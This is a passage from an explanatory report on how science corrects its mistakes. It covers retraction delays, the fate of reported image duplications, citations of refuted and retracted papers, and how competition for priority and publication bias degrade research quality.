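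Hindawi also made most of its retractions in bulk. After Wiley bought the publisher in 2021, investigators found large numbers of papers from paper mills, businesses that produce fake manuscripts and sell places on the author list. Hindawi retracted more than 11,000 papers between late 2022 and early 2024. Its median delay was 480 days, and IOS Press, which also retracted in bulk, had a median of 651, so even bulk retraction is slow when the publisher discovers the problem late.

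PLOS comes last, but it also retracts more of its papers than any publisher in the table except Hindawi and IOS Press. Its retractions have many causes, and many are of old papers. Diligence can make a publisher look slow. Suppose a publisher has 100 faulty papers, retracts 20 of them after one year and ignores the rest. Its median delay is one year. If it later retracts another 60 when they are eight years old, the median rises to eight years, even though far fewer faulty papers remain unretracted.

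### Papers missing from the averages

The same problem affects every delay figure in the previous paragraphs, because they describe only papers that a journal did retract. Joëts and Mignon draw a survival curve, the kind of graph doctors use to show what share of patients is alive after a given number of years. Doctors include patients who are still living, but every paper on this curve has already been retracted, so the curve has to fall to zero no matter how many faulty papers remain in the journals. The median of 640 days is the typical age of a retracted paper at retraction, and it is almost no guide to how long a faulty paper is likely to go unretracted.

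Counting from publication creates a different problem because it combines the time before anyone complained with the time the journal took to respond. A three-year delay could mean that an editor dealt promptly with a well-hidden flaw once it was reported, or that an editor did nothing about an obvious one. The combined figure hides how long journals leave complaints unanswered, though it doesn't in itself make them look faster than they are. In 2020, Bik used her blog, Science Integrity Digest, to criticise the paper that claimed hydroxychloroquine could treat COVID-19. Her criticism appeared within days of the paper's publication and the retraction came more than four years later, so nearly all of the delay fell after the criticism was public.

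A fair measurement needs a list of faulty papers made before anyone knows how the journals will respond, the date someone reported each paper, and a count years later that includes the papers that were neither corrected nor retracted. Bik has such a list.

### What became of 782 reported papers

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, screened 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. All of them mentioned Western blots, pictures in which dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains. Bik checked the images by eye, at about a minute per paper, for pictures that appeared twice but supposedly showed different experiments. Her two co-authors helped rule out false alarms. They found such duplicates in 782 papers, or 3.8%.

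In 230 of these, the authors had used the same picture twice, which is often an honest mistake. In 356, someone had shifted, rotated or flipped the copy. The remaining 196 had duplicated pieces within an image, such as a copied and pasted band, which Bik regards as almost certainly deliberate. Bik reported the papers to their journals, most of them in 2015, and has since kept a tally. She gave the 2019 figures in her Science Chronicle interview and the latest in Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world* (2026).

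| Outcome | July 2019 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted | 44 | 177 |
| Expression of concern | 2 | 42 |
| Corrected | 196 | 256 |
| No formal action | 540 | 307 |
| Share with any formal action | 31% | 61% |

Journals had acted on fewer than a third of the reported papers after four or five years, and on three fifths after about eleven. The median wait for any response, including a small correction, was therefore between about five and eleven years. If journals issued notices at an even pace between the two counts, they had acted on half the papers by late 2023, about eight years after most of the reports. Only 23% of the papers have been retracted, so there is no median wait for retraction.

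Because of the selection effect, anyone who had looked in 2019 at only the 242 papers with a notice would have found that journals always responded within five years.

The slower responses were also more severe. Retractions made up 18% of the actions up to July 2019 and, in net terms, 57% of those since. This agrees with Joëts and Mignon's finding that data problems take longest, and it means that the papers most in need of a warning often went longest without one.

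A volunteer sending in hundreds of complaints at once may have created an unusual backlog. PLOS ONE had 348 of the 782 papers, and Bik said the journal was unresponsive for about three years before it began to catch up. Some editors may also have examined an image and reasonably decided that the duplication did no harm. But duplicated images are among the easiest errors to confirm, because an editor can compare the two pictures without arguing about statistics or repeating an experiment. Complaints about subtler flaws probably fare worse.

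Whether a faulty paper is retracted or corrected depends heavily on the journal that published it. Bik reported 30 papers to *Cytokine*, an Elsevier journal, in October 2015. Her *Is science self-correcting?* (Science Integrity Digest, 2026) reports that the journal had retracted two and corrected two by June 2026. The Spandidos and Hindawi journals on her list, by contrast, acted on almost every paper. One dental research group in Seoul wrote four of the 782 papers, and Bik reported all four. *BioMed Research International* and *PLOS ONE* each retracted one, while *Cytokine* has not acted on its two.

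Bik thinks editors prefer a correction to a retraction because it spares everyone embarrassment and keeps the paper citable, which protects the journal's citation-based impact factor. The six-year limit that some editors applied also excluded many of her cases from the start. In 2015, it ruled out anything published before 2009.

### When the journal does the checking

*Molecular and Cellular Biology* searched its own archive for duplicated images. Bik, Fang and colleagues screened 960 of its papers from 2009 to 2016 and flagged 59, as they reported in *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*. By 2018 the journal had corrected 41 of these, retracted five and taken no action on 13, so 78% received a notice. Most of the duplications were mistakes in assembling the figures, and a correction was enough.

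This journal's editor-in-chief was one of the people running the check, so no outsider had to persuade a reluctant editor. Competition played no visible part. The Scientist's *Journal Cleans Up Image Archives* reported that none of the papers in the first batch of notices had drawn a complaint on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, mostly anonymously. Some of these papers had been available to specialists for years.

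Outsiders now have better tools for finding faulty papers, but they still depend on the journals to correct or retract them. In 2023, Aquarius and Wever began a review of animal studies on preventing brain injury after a haemorrhagic stroke, which is caused by bleeding. They noticed that almost every treatment had been studied only once, which is odd for promising results, and then that the same pictures of brain tissue appeared in different papers. They gave up the review and audited the field instead, with the help of ImageTwin, a program that compares images against a large library. Of 608 studies, more than 240 (40%) had problematic images, and 133 contained an image that also appeared in another publication.

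By October 2025, journals had retracted 19 of these papers and corrected 55, mostly after the two researchers alerted them. That is about 31% of the problematic papers. Bik's list had reached the same share by 2019, after about twice as long. Journals may be getting faster, although more than two thirds of the papers still had no notice.

Some notices did not solve the problem. One in six of the corrected papers still had image problems, perhaps because editors accepted replacement images without checking them, or because ImageTwin's library had since grown. Some journals swapped the figures without telling readers. Wever described how, of three articles with the same image, one could be retracted, one corrected and one left untouched. The journal *Stroke* put expressions of concern on papers linked to a researcher at Loma Linda University in California and is waiting for the university to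 finish its review.

### What rising retraction counts show

Journals retracted a record of more than 10,000 papers in 2023, bringing the total past 50,000, according to Nature's *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023* (2023). The Retraction Watch database passed 66,000 retractions in 2026. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop's blog, deevybee (2026), cites a count of more than 134,000 from the Problematic Paper Screener, which also includes removed and withdrawn papers.

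A few clean-ups account for much of the growth in retractions. Hindawi and IEEE together issued 47% of the retractions in Oppenlaender's ten-publisher sample. If Nature's total and Retraction Watch's are comparable, the number of retractions per year has fallen well below 10,000 since Hindawi's mass retractions. A single journal can still cause a jump. *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal under investigation for suspected paper-mill activity, retracted 119 papers in October 2026 alone (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026).

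A rising number of retractions could mean that scientists cheat more or that more people are looking for faulty papers. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, favours the second explanation and compares the extra scrutiny to cancer screening, which finds cases that used to go unseen. Bradford, in *Rising Retraction Rates*, quotes him calling the increase "a good thing", because it means journals are cleaning up the record.

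Bik, Casadevall and Fang had evidence that faulty papers had become more common, and were not just being detected more often. They applied the same method to papers from twenty different years, so changes in the number of people looking for errors could not affect the result. Fewer than 2% of the papers from 1995 to 2002 had duplicated images, and the share then rose to around 4% and stayed there. They acknowledged that blurrier figures may have hidden some older cases, and that image-editing software made both mistakes and fraud easier.

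Under either explanation, the number of retractions doesn't measure how many papers are wrong. In May 2016 PubMed listed 4,160 retracted papers among 24 million, or about one in 5,800. Around that time, Bik was finding problems in one in 26 of the papers she screened by taking a quick look at the images. A low count also doesn't show whether a journal is careful or negligent. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspects figures before publication, had duplicated images in only 0.3% of its screened papers and so had little to retract. *Cytokine* also has few retractions from Bik's list, but it has left 26 of the 30 papers she reported unchanged.

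## Do scientists stop relying on a finding once it has been refuted?

The last step in correcting a mistake is for scientists to stop relying on it. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers count citations, the references that papers make to earlier work. If a refuted paper's citations fall, they infer that scientists rely on it less.

### What a citation measures

Citation counts are a crude measure of reliance, because an author may cite a paper to build on it, to criticise it, or just to credit a method. Some authors copy references from other papers without reading the work. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, collected 632 papers that cited one of five psychology studies. Five of the 632 listed the study among their references but never mentioned it in the text. Copied references usually cannot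 be spotted this way, so it is hard to know how common copying is.

A paper's age also affects its citations, which typically rise for several years and then decline even if nobody has found fault with it. So a fall after a refutation means little until it is compared with the citations the paper would otherwise have received. Researchers have estimated that number in different ways, which explains much of their disagreement about the effect of refutation.

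### Citations after a failed replication

In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, Paul von Hippel (2022) tracked citations of 98 psychology articles whose replications were published in 2015. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced citations by 5% to 9% on average, a difference small enough to be chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication. In *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, Schafmeister (2021) examined 95 of the same replications and also found little sign that citations changed in response to the results.

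Von Hippel partly blames search engines. Services such as Google Scholar rank articles with many citations higher, so a new replication appears below the study it contradicts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Methods* article. He compared new scientists to explorers setting off for the Kong Mountains, which mapmakers copied from map to map for decades until explorers found no mountains there.

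Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, combined 41 of the psychology replications with all 39 from the economics project and the *Nature* and *Science* project. By the end of 2019, the papers that had failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that had succeeded, or about 16 more per year. The gap did not change significantly after the replication results came out. Among later citations of 34 of the failures, only 12% acknowledged that the finding had failed to replicate or that the evidence was mixed.

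Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that editors and reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, since experts in prediction markets had doubted many of the papers that later failed to replicate, but they could not test this. Carol Ting and Andrew Gelman (2024) criticised the study in a blog post with the same title as the paper. Gelman noted that the press release described the failed papers as cited "153 times more", when 153 is the number of extra citations. Ting objected to sorting papers into two groups by whether a single replication reached a p-value of 5%. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had also tried a graded measure, the size of the new effect relative to the original. Papers with stronger replications again had fewer citations, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. A reader of the post offered a simpler explanation that doesn't require lenient reviewers: surprising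 results are more likely to be flukes, and they also attract more attention.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, tested whether 228 psychology papers were cited less after they failed to replicate. They used each paper as its own control and modelled how citations rise and fall with a paper's age. After the failure, the papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% below the predicted 24.1. The decline grew over time in every version of the model they tried, by roughly 9% for each further year in the main one. The immediate drop disappeared in one version.

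In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2022) examined 204 replicated economics studies, 111 of which the replicators said they had refuted. To compare with each study, they searched 112,000 other papers for ones published in the same year that had received nearly the same number of citations each year until the replication. They found no evidence that refuted papers lost citations afterwards.

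### Why the estimates differ

| Papers studied | Comparison | Citations after a failed replication |
|---|---|---|
| 98 in psychology | papers that replicated | 5–9% fewer, within the range of chance |
| 80 in psychology, economics, *Nature* and *Science* | papers that replicated | gap in favour of failed papers did not change significantly |
| 204 in economics | similar papers without a replication | no evidence of a drop |
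| 228 in psychology | the same papers' earlier trend | 14% fewer, with the decline growing over time |

The main result from the 80 papers is compatible with a later decline in citations. A finding can be cited more than its peers from the start, be cited somewhat less after it fails to replicate, and still be ahead. The citation gap is also uncertain outside the most famous journals. The estimated gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that it was small and not significant in the psychology project alone.

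Sample size explains part of the disagreement in psychology. Clark and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 100 papers that failed to replicate for an 80% chance of detecting the immediate drop. Von Hippel had about 60, so his estimated decline of 5% to 9% could well reflect a real decline of the size Clark and colleagues found.

How long a study tracks citations also matters. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's counts stopped at the end of 2019, barely a year after the *Nature* and *Science* replications came out, while Clark and colleagues had data up to the end of 2022. If scientists abandon a finding gradually, an early count will miss most of the change. A short tracking period can't explain the economics result, though, because Coupé and Reed reached the same conclusion using only papers with at least five years of later citations.

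The 14% figure may be too high because the study had no comparison group of papers that replicated. Psychologists became warier of small studies during those years, which could have reduced citations to sound and unsound papers alike. Clark and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out such causes. The figure may also understate the fall in approving citations, because the study did not separate these from critical ones. Clark and colleagues cite estimates that 3% to 12% of citations after a failed replication are critical. If no citations were critical before the failure, approving citations fell by about 16% to 24%, so at least three quarters of them continued over the period studied.

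Some of that may be reasonable, since one failed replication rarely settles the matter. But a careful author would mention the replication and say why it is not decisive.

### Four findings that failed badly

Hardwicke and colleagues picked four well-known findings for which the replication was much stronger than the original study. Psychologists had repeated each original study in many laboratories at once, with 23 to 211 times as many participants, and found almost no effect. One finding was "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use. The others were that people find cartoons funnier when they hold a pen in their mouth in a way that forces a smile, that glimpses of money make people favour free markets, and that glimpses of the American flag make people more conservative.

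The classic ego depletion paper, from 1998, received 191 citations in 2015, the year before the replication, and 199 in 2019. Favourable citations made up 79% of its total before the replication and 77% afterwards. In 2019 only 18% of the papers citing it also cited the replication. Citations of the smiling study fell from 56 to 41 over the same years, the favourable share dropped from 88% to 78%, and the share of citing papers that mentioned the replication rose from 13% to 41%. Citations of other papers from the same journals and years held steady or rose, so age alone probably does not explain the fall.

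Across the cases, 60 papers cited the original favourably and also cited the replication, and about half of these gave a reason for still trusting the original. They usually argued that the replication had used different methods or missed a condition the effect depends on. Pesquisa FAPESP's *The slow path to self-correction in science* reports that Fritz Strack, who led the smiling study, argued that the new participants knew a camera was filming them, which might have changed their behaviour. The ego depletion replication had also used a computer task that was not in the 1998 study. Few of the defenders had worked on the original studies. Of the 45 papers that offered such arguments, three had an author of an original study and nine had someone who had previously worked with its first author.

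The pattern also appears in medicine. In 2007 John Ioannidis and colleagues examined three claims based on observing patients: that vitamin E protects the heart, that beta-carotene prevents cancer, and that oestrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease. Randomised trials had contradicted all three. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that citations fell very slowly after the trials and that many researchers kept citing the claims with approval.

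Citation counts for a single paper can fail to show that its field is in decline. The money and flag studies belong to social priming, research on how subtle cues change people's behaviour. Clancy points to a report in *Nature* that work using social priming declined rapidly after widespread failures to replicate. This evidence is anecdotal, but psychologists would plausibly stop running such experiments before they stopped mentioning the famous ones.

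### Citations after a retraction

Older studies found that scientists respond much more strongly to a retraction. Coupé and Reed summarise two that compared retracted biomedical papers with similar papers. Furman and colleagues (2012) estimated that retraction reduced yearly citations by 65%, and Azoulay and colleagues (2015) estimated 69%. Azoulay's team also found that citations to papers on related topics fell by 5% to 10%, so some readers became wary of the whole line of work. Lu and colleagues (2013) found that citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by 6.9% a year after a retraction, but not when the authors had reported the error themselves.

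In 2026, the sleuths Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland reached the opposite conclusion after studying 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, an Iranian nutrition researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*. They had reported all the papers to the journals in 2019. Journals had since retracted 23, issued expressions of concern for 38, put other notices on 41, and left 70 unmarked. Citations to the marked and unmarked papers rose at a similar rate, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, and then declined in the same way.

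The notices appeared about five years after publication on average, when citations were already near or past their peak. The four sleuths think the trials had by then become embedded in the literature. A later retraction prevents fewer citations. Suppose a paper would receive ten citations a year for ten years, and a retraction would cut later citations by 65%. Retracting the paper after one year would reduce its total from 100 citations to about 42, while retracting it after five years would reduce the total to about 68.

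Delay can explain why a notice prevents few citations in total, but the yearly rate should still have dropped after the notice. The result probably differs from the older ones because most of the Asemi notices were milder than a retraction. Many were editor's notes that appeared on the article's web page but never reached the databases scientists search. The comparison is also imperfect because the unmarked papers are by Asemi too, and anyone who had learned to distrust Asemi's work would have avoided them as well. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, doubts that the result holds for other authors. The sleuths think it does, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers.

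Even a very fast retraction doesn't stop citations. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a paper linking the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among COVID-19 patients. It relied on hospital records supposedly collected by the company Surgisphere, which would not let independent reviewers examine them. The journal retracted the paper in June. By 6 February 2025 it had 1,872 citations, according to Joëts and Mignon, and nearly all must have appeared after the retraction. But those citations include papers that cite the study as a scandal, as Joëts and Mignon's does, so the total doesn't show how many scientists still relied on the result.

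### Wikipedia and medical reviews

Some readers learn about research secondhand, from sources such as Wikipedia. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction, and 20.1% after it without any warning in the text. The other 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start, which is a legitimate use.

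The problematic citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before an editor removed them or added a warning in the text. Shi and colleagues did not count warnings that appeared only in the reference list, so readers who checked the list may have learned of some retractions sooner. Pages with uncorrected citations had received more than 250 million views by October 2024, although most of those visitors probably never read the sentence with the citation.

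Wikipedia editors fixed citations of retracted papers sooner when a program called RetractionBot had marked them. They were slower to fix citations of papers that scientists had cited often, perhaps because such papers look authoritative.

Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a question, and on the guidelines that draw on them. If a journal retracts one of the trials, somebody has to redo the review's calculations. Researchers who reported at the Peer Review Congress emailed people who had written reviews or guidelines citing retracted trials. Emailing more of the authors brought more replies but no more corrections. Some authors knew about the retraction and still left their work unchanged, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

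### What scientists privately believe

Citations are a poor guide to whether scientists believe a finding. A scientist who no longer trusts a finding may still cite it because reviewers expect the classic reference, and another may stop citing it but still believe it. Authors sometimes lose faith in their own papers without telling anyone. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* describes a project that invited psychologists to declare publicly that they had lost confidence in one of their findings. The articles they named had 1,559 citations by April 2020, and one article accounted for 740 of them.

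Researchers can ask scientists what they believe. In a 2021 study, research psychologists changed their minds modestly after seeing replication results. Hardwicke and colleagues, who mention the study, caution that people may answer differently when they know they are being studied or when their own work is at stake.

Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, gave psychologists the results of four imaginary experiments testing the same theory. The psychologists believed the theory more when more of the results were significant, but many gave mixed results too little weight. If a theory were false and nobody manipulated the analysis, chance would produce two or more significant results out of four only about 1.4% of the time. So psychologists can be too sceptical when they see all the evidence together,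 even though their citations suggest that they are too trusting. The paper's abstract mistakenly said that psychologists "overestimate" the evidence in such cases, and more than two years passed before a notice from van den Akker and colleagues (2025) changed the word to "underestimate".

How people learn of a failed replication also affects whether they keep believing the original finding. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, ran three experiments on belief in a finding that a later study had invalidated. Belief fell sharply when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original, and when the original researchers conceded that they had been wrong. Most of the failed replications in the 2015 psychology project met neither condition. The original studies had appeared in psychology journals, the replications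 appeared in *Science*, and few of the original researchers conceded. Eriksson and Simpson's participants were members of the public, though, so scientists may react differently.

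## Does the race for credit make results less reliable?

Competition affects how scientists work before they publish, as well as how they treat each other's papers afterwards. Charles Darwin complained that the custom of naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". If he was right, competition causes some of the mistakes it should expose. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein recall his remark in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) and test the idea with a model of a scientific race and records of about 20,000 projects.

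### When to stop working

In the model, two scientists pursue the same project and neither can see how far the other has got. Each decides how much to invest in getting started, which may fail, and then how long to work before publishing. More time improves the result, with diminishing returns, but gives the rival more opportunity to publish first. A scientist who gets started chooses the working time m that maximises

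e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [w × F + (1 − w) × S].

P is the project's potential, the acclaim a perfect result would bring, and Q(m) is the quality reached after time m, as a share of perfection. F and S are the shares of credit for finishing first and second, and w is the chance of finishing first, which falls as m rises. The first term discounts later rewards at a rate r. A scientist with a likely rival stops sooner than one working alone, and sooner still if the two probably started at about the same time or if F is much larger than S.

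In the model, a project's importance, P, multiplies everything else in the expression, so it doesn't change the best stopping time by itself. Without rivals, scientists would spend as long on a famous problem as on an obscure one. But a larger P makes it worth investing more to get started, so important projects attract more competitors, and everyone hurries. The model therefore predicts that scientists do their lowest-quality work on the most important projects.

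### Grading protein structures

Structural biologists, unlike researchers in most fields, can grade how well a study was carried out separately from how interesting it is. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Growing better crystals and improving the fit take time, and the scientist decides when the model is good enough.

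Journals require authors to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive whose software calculates or checks the quality scores, so authors can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three scores: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model predicts data left out of the fitting, and what share of the bond angles are implausible. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts available before anyone began studying it, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

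They then compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of potential) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Among some 16,000 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, the promising proteins were over 60% more likely to involve two teams finishing at about the same time. Scientists typically took 1.8 years to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure for the unpromising proteins, and about two and a half months less for the promising ones. The quality of the promising structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. A gap of about half a standard deviation remained between projects run by the same senior scientist, so careless scientists choosing promising proteins probably don't explain the whole gap.

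Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which predicts quality well, and the gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other laboratories, so priority matters less to them. An intrinsically difficult protein should be difficult for them too.

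For the least promising proteins, ordinary laboratories and genomics groups produced structures of similar quality. Quality fell in both as a protein's potential rose, but it fell more steeply in the ordinary laboratories, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate of the effect of competition, since the genomics groups may also care somewhat about priority. The comparison is imperfect because the genomics groups tend to choose smaller and simpler proteins, but difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

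In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told there was probably no rival. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks, with a drop of 3.4% on an index of six checks and larger drops of 5% to 10% for repeating key experiments and running additional ones. More than 8,000 researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics and social psychology, gave broadly similar answers. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied. Some may also not have wanted to admit to cutting corners, which could explain why they planned to spend a third less time but do almost as many checks.

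### Who repairs the rushed work?

Rushed structures can be good enough to show roughly what a protein does. Designing a drug to fit the protein takes more precision, and 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss a common threshold for the detail of the X-ray data. Other scientists later improved many of the structures. When Hill and Stein replaced each original with the best version deposited later, about three quarters of the loss in quality from racing disappeared. On average, the first improvement came 3.1 years after the original, and the best version came after 4.1 years. Like the average delay before a retraction, these averages include only cases in which somebody acted.

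This field is unusually well suited to correcting mistakes, because the archive displays the scores on every protein's page and many people want accurate structures of important proteins. Corrections are still expensive, because a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimated that racing has cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. They multiplied the number of repeated structures by the cost of solving one, about 120,000 dollars, and varied both figures to get the range.

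The upper figure counts every repeat of a known structure, whether or not it improved on the original. Counting only repeats that improved on every measure gives 1.5 to 3 billion. Even that may be too high, since scientists with better equipment would probably have redone some careful structures too. But neither figure includes losses from waiting three or four years for a usable structure. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill said that society is in some ways probably happy to pay for the repeats, though different incentives might avoid the expense.

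### What second place costs

How much scientists rush should depend on what they expect to lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the actual loss, using the same archive. The archive keeps a new structure secret until the paper appears, or for up to a year. Hill and Stein used its dates to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two teams independently finished the same protein before either could see the other's work.

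One of them concerned an enzyme that bacteria use to break down camphor, bound to its partner protein. According to an earlier version of *Scooped!* (2023), a team at Leiden University in the Netherlands collected its X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure one week earlier and published two months earlier, in *Science*. The Leiden paper, with an essentially identical structure, appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received fewer citations.

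Across all the races, the penalty for losing was limited. The losing paper was 2.6% less likely to be published, about 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and received 21% fewer citations. Most of the lost citations came from publishing in a lesser journal. The losers' later papers also received 20% fewer citations, and 34% fewer if the scientists were new to the field.

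Citations depended on a laboratory's reputation as well as on being first. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it received 65% of the pair's citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. The quality scores of the competing structures hardly differed, so the gap apparently came from reputation.

Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to guess the odds and costs for a finished, very promising project that a rival beat into *Science*. The biologists were far too pessimistic:

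| | Biologists' estimate | All projects in the archive | Cases most like the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by the second paper | 59% | 21% | 14% |

In the model, fear of rivals is enough to make a scientist hurry, so these beliefs probably damage the work more than the real penalty would. Some journals have tried to reduce the fear. In *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Hill and Stein cite *eLife*'s 2017 promise not to penalise a manuscript because a similar paper had appeared a few weeks or months earlier. Telling scientists the real odds would be even easier, though nobody has shown that this would slow them down.

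### The file drawer

Competition can also distort the literature when scientists finish a study too early, or when they don't finish it at all because the result looks unlikely to bring credit. Null results rarely bring credit, so these studies stay unpublished in what psychologists call the file drawer. Scientists contribute to publication bias in this way, and critics may see the lucky false positives but not the studies that contradict them.

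Measuring how many studies go unpublished requires a list of studies drawn up before anyone knew the results. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in the archive of a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of Americans. Experts review each proposal before the programme accepts it, and studies must be large enough to have adequate statistical power, so the unpublished experiments were not simply the badly designed ones.

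The 221 experiments dated from 2002 to 2012. Researchers had published about 60% of those with strong results and 50% of those with mixed results, but only 20% of those with null results. They had never written up 65% of the null results. Once a study was written up, its chance of publication no longer depended significantly on the result. Using the rounded figures, journals published about 57% of the null results that researchers wrote up, compared with 60% of all written-up studies.

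This seems to clear the editors only in part, because researchers who wrote up their null results probably had the most interesting ones. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written up theirs, 15 said they saw no prospect of publication, and another nine had given other projects priority. Two researchers whose experiments had produced null results eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. Readers of those papers would not have known about the larger, better studies that had failed.

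In *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025) followed later projects in the same programme. They found that scholars still tended to leave insignificant results unwritten, but much less than in the earlier decade. They connect the improvement to growing recognition that null results matter, at a time when many social scientists were campaigning for more open research.

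Elsewhere, null results remain hard to find. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used language models to extract findings from about 100,000 political science articles published between 2010 and 2024. Fewer than 2% of the articles that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. This doesn't mean that 98% of tests succeed, since some null results may appear later in the article or alongside a positive one. But a reader who skims abstracts will learn almost nothing about failed hypotheses.

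### Accepting papers before the results are in

A registered report removes the reward for a positive result. Researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal then decides whether to publish the study. If the journal accepts, it publishes the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. Neither editors nor authors can then discard a study because the result was negative.

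In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 published registered reports in psychology and 152 randomly drawn ordinary papers. The data supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% can't be an honest success rate. The share of positive tests is π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05, where π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, they would need an average power of 96% to get that many positive results. If a fifth of their hypotheses were false, even perfect power would give only 81%. By contrast, we would expect 44% if half the hypotheses were true and studies had about 83% power.

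The gap also suggests how many negative results might go unpublished. If 44% were the true success rate for all psychology, there should be about 122 negative results for every 96 positive ones, whereas ordinary papers report four. The other 118 probably weren't all left unpublished, because researchers can also turn a null result into a positive one by trying several outcomes or ways of excluding participants and reporting the one that works. Five independent attempts at the 5% level give a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

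Psychologists may also choose the registered format for claims they already doubt, particularly when replicating someone else's work. That would lower the 44% for reasons unrelated to bias, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations. But doubt about the claims can't explain the 96%, which no plausible choice of hypotheses would produce.

### Models of careless science

Several formal models, with different assumptions about scientists, show how rewards for credit could make a whole field less reliable. In Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath's *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), this can happen even if scientists don't respond to incentives. Their simulation has 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, and more effort reduces false positives but slows the work. Laboratories that publish more positive results are more likely to produce successors, much as successful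 professors train students who found their own laboratories. The successors copy their parents' methods with small random changes.

Each laboratory started with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and one in ten of its hypotheses was true. These are the figures from the earlier example of 1,000 tested ideas, where 36% of the discoveries were false. Effort then declined over the generations because less careful laboratories published more. At the lowest level of effort in the model, with power still at 80%, the false-positive rate is 67%. Scientists testing the same 1,000 ideas would then make 80 true discoveries and 600 false ones.

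Smaldino and McElreath then let the laboratories in their model replicate each other's work. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost as much credit as it would gain from a hundred publications. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, because the most successful laboratories were still those that had cut corners without being caught. The result depends on the assumption that careers depend on the number of positive papers and that nobody hiring a scientist looks at how the work was done. That is too bleak for some fields, but Smaldino and McElreath also examined reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, and found that studies had on average only 24% power to detect a small effect, with no sign of improvement.

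The philosopher Remco Heesen reached a similar conclusion by assuming that scientists are rational. *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* (2018) describes a scientist who can work faster by accepting less reproducible results. Reviewers can't reliably tell which results will hold up, so a paper earns credit when it is published, even if it is wrong. A wrong result harms society more than it harms the scientist, so the scientist works faster than is best for society.

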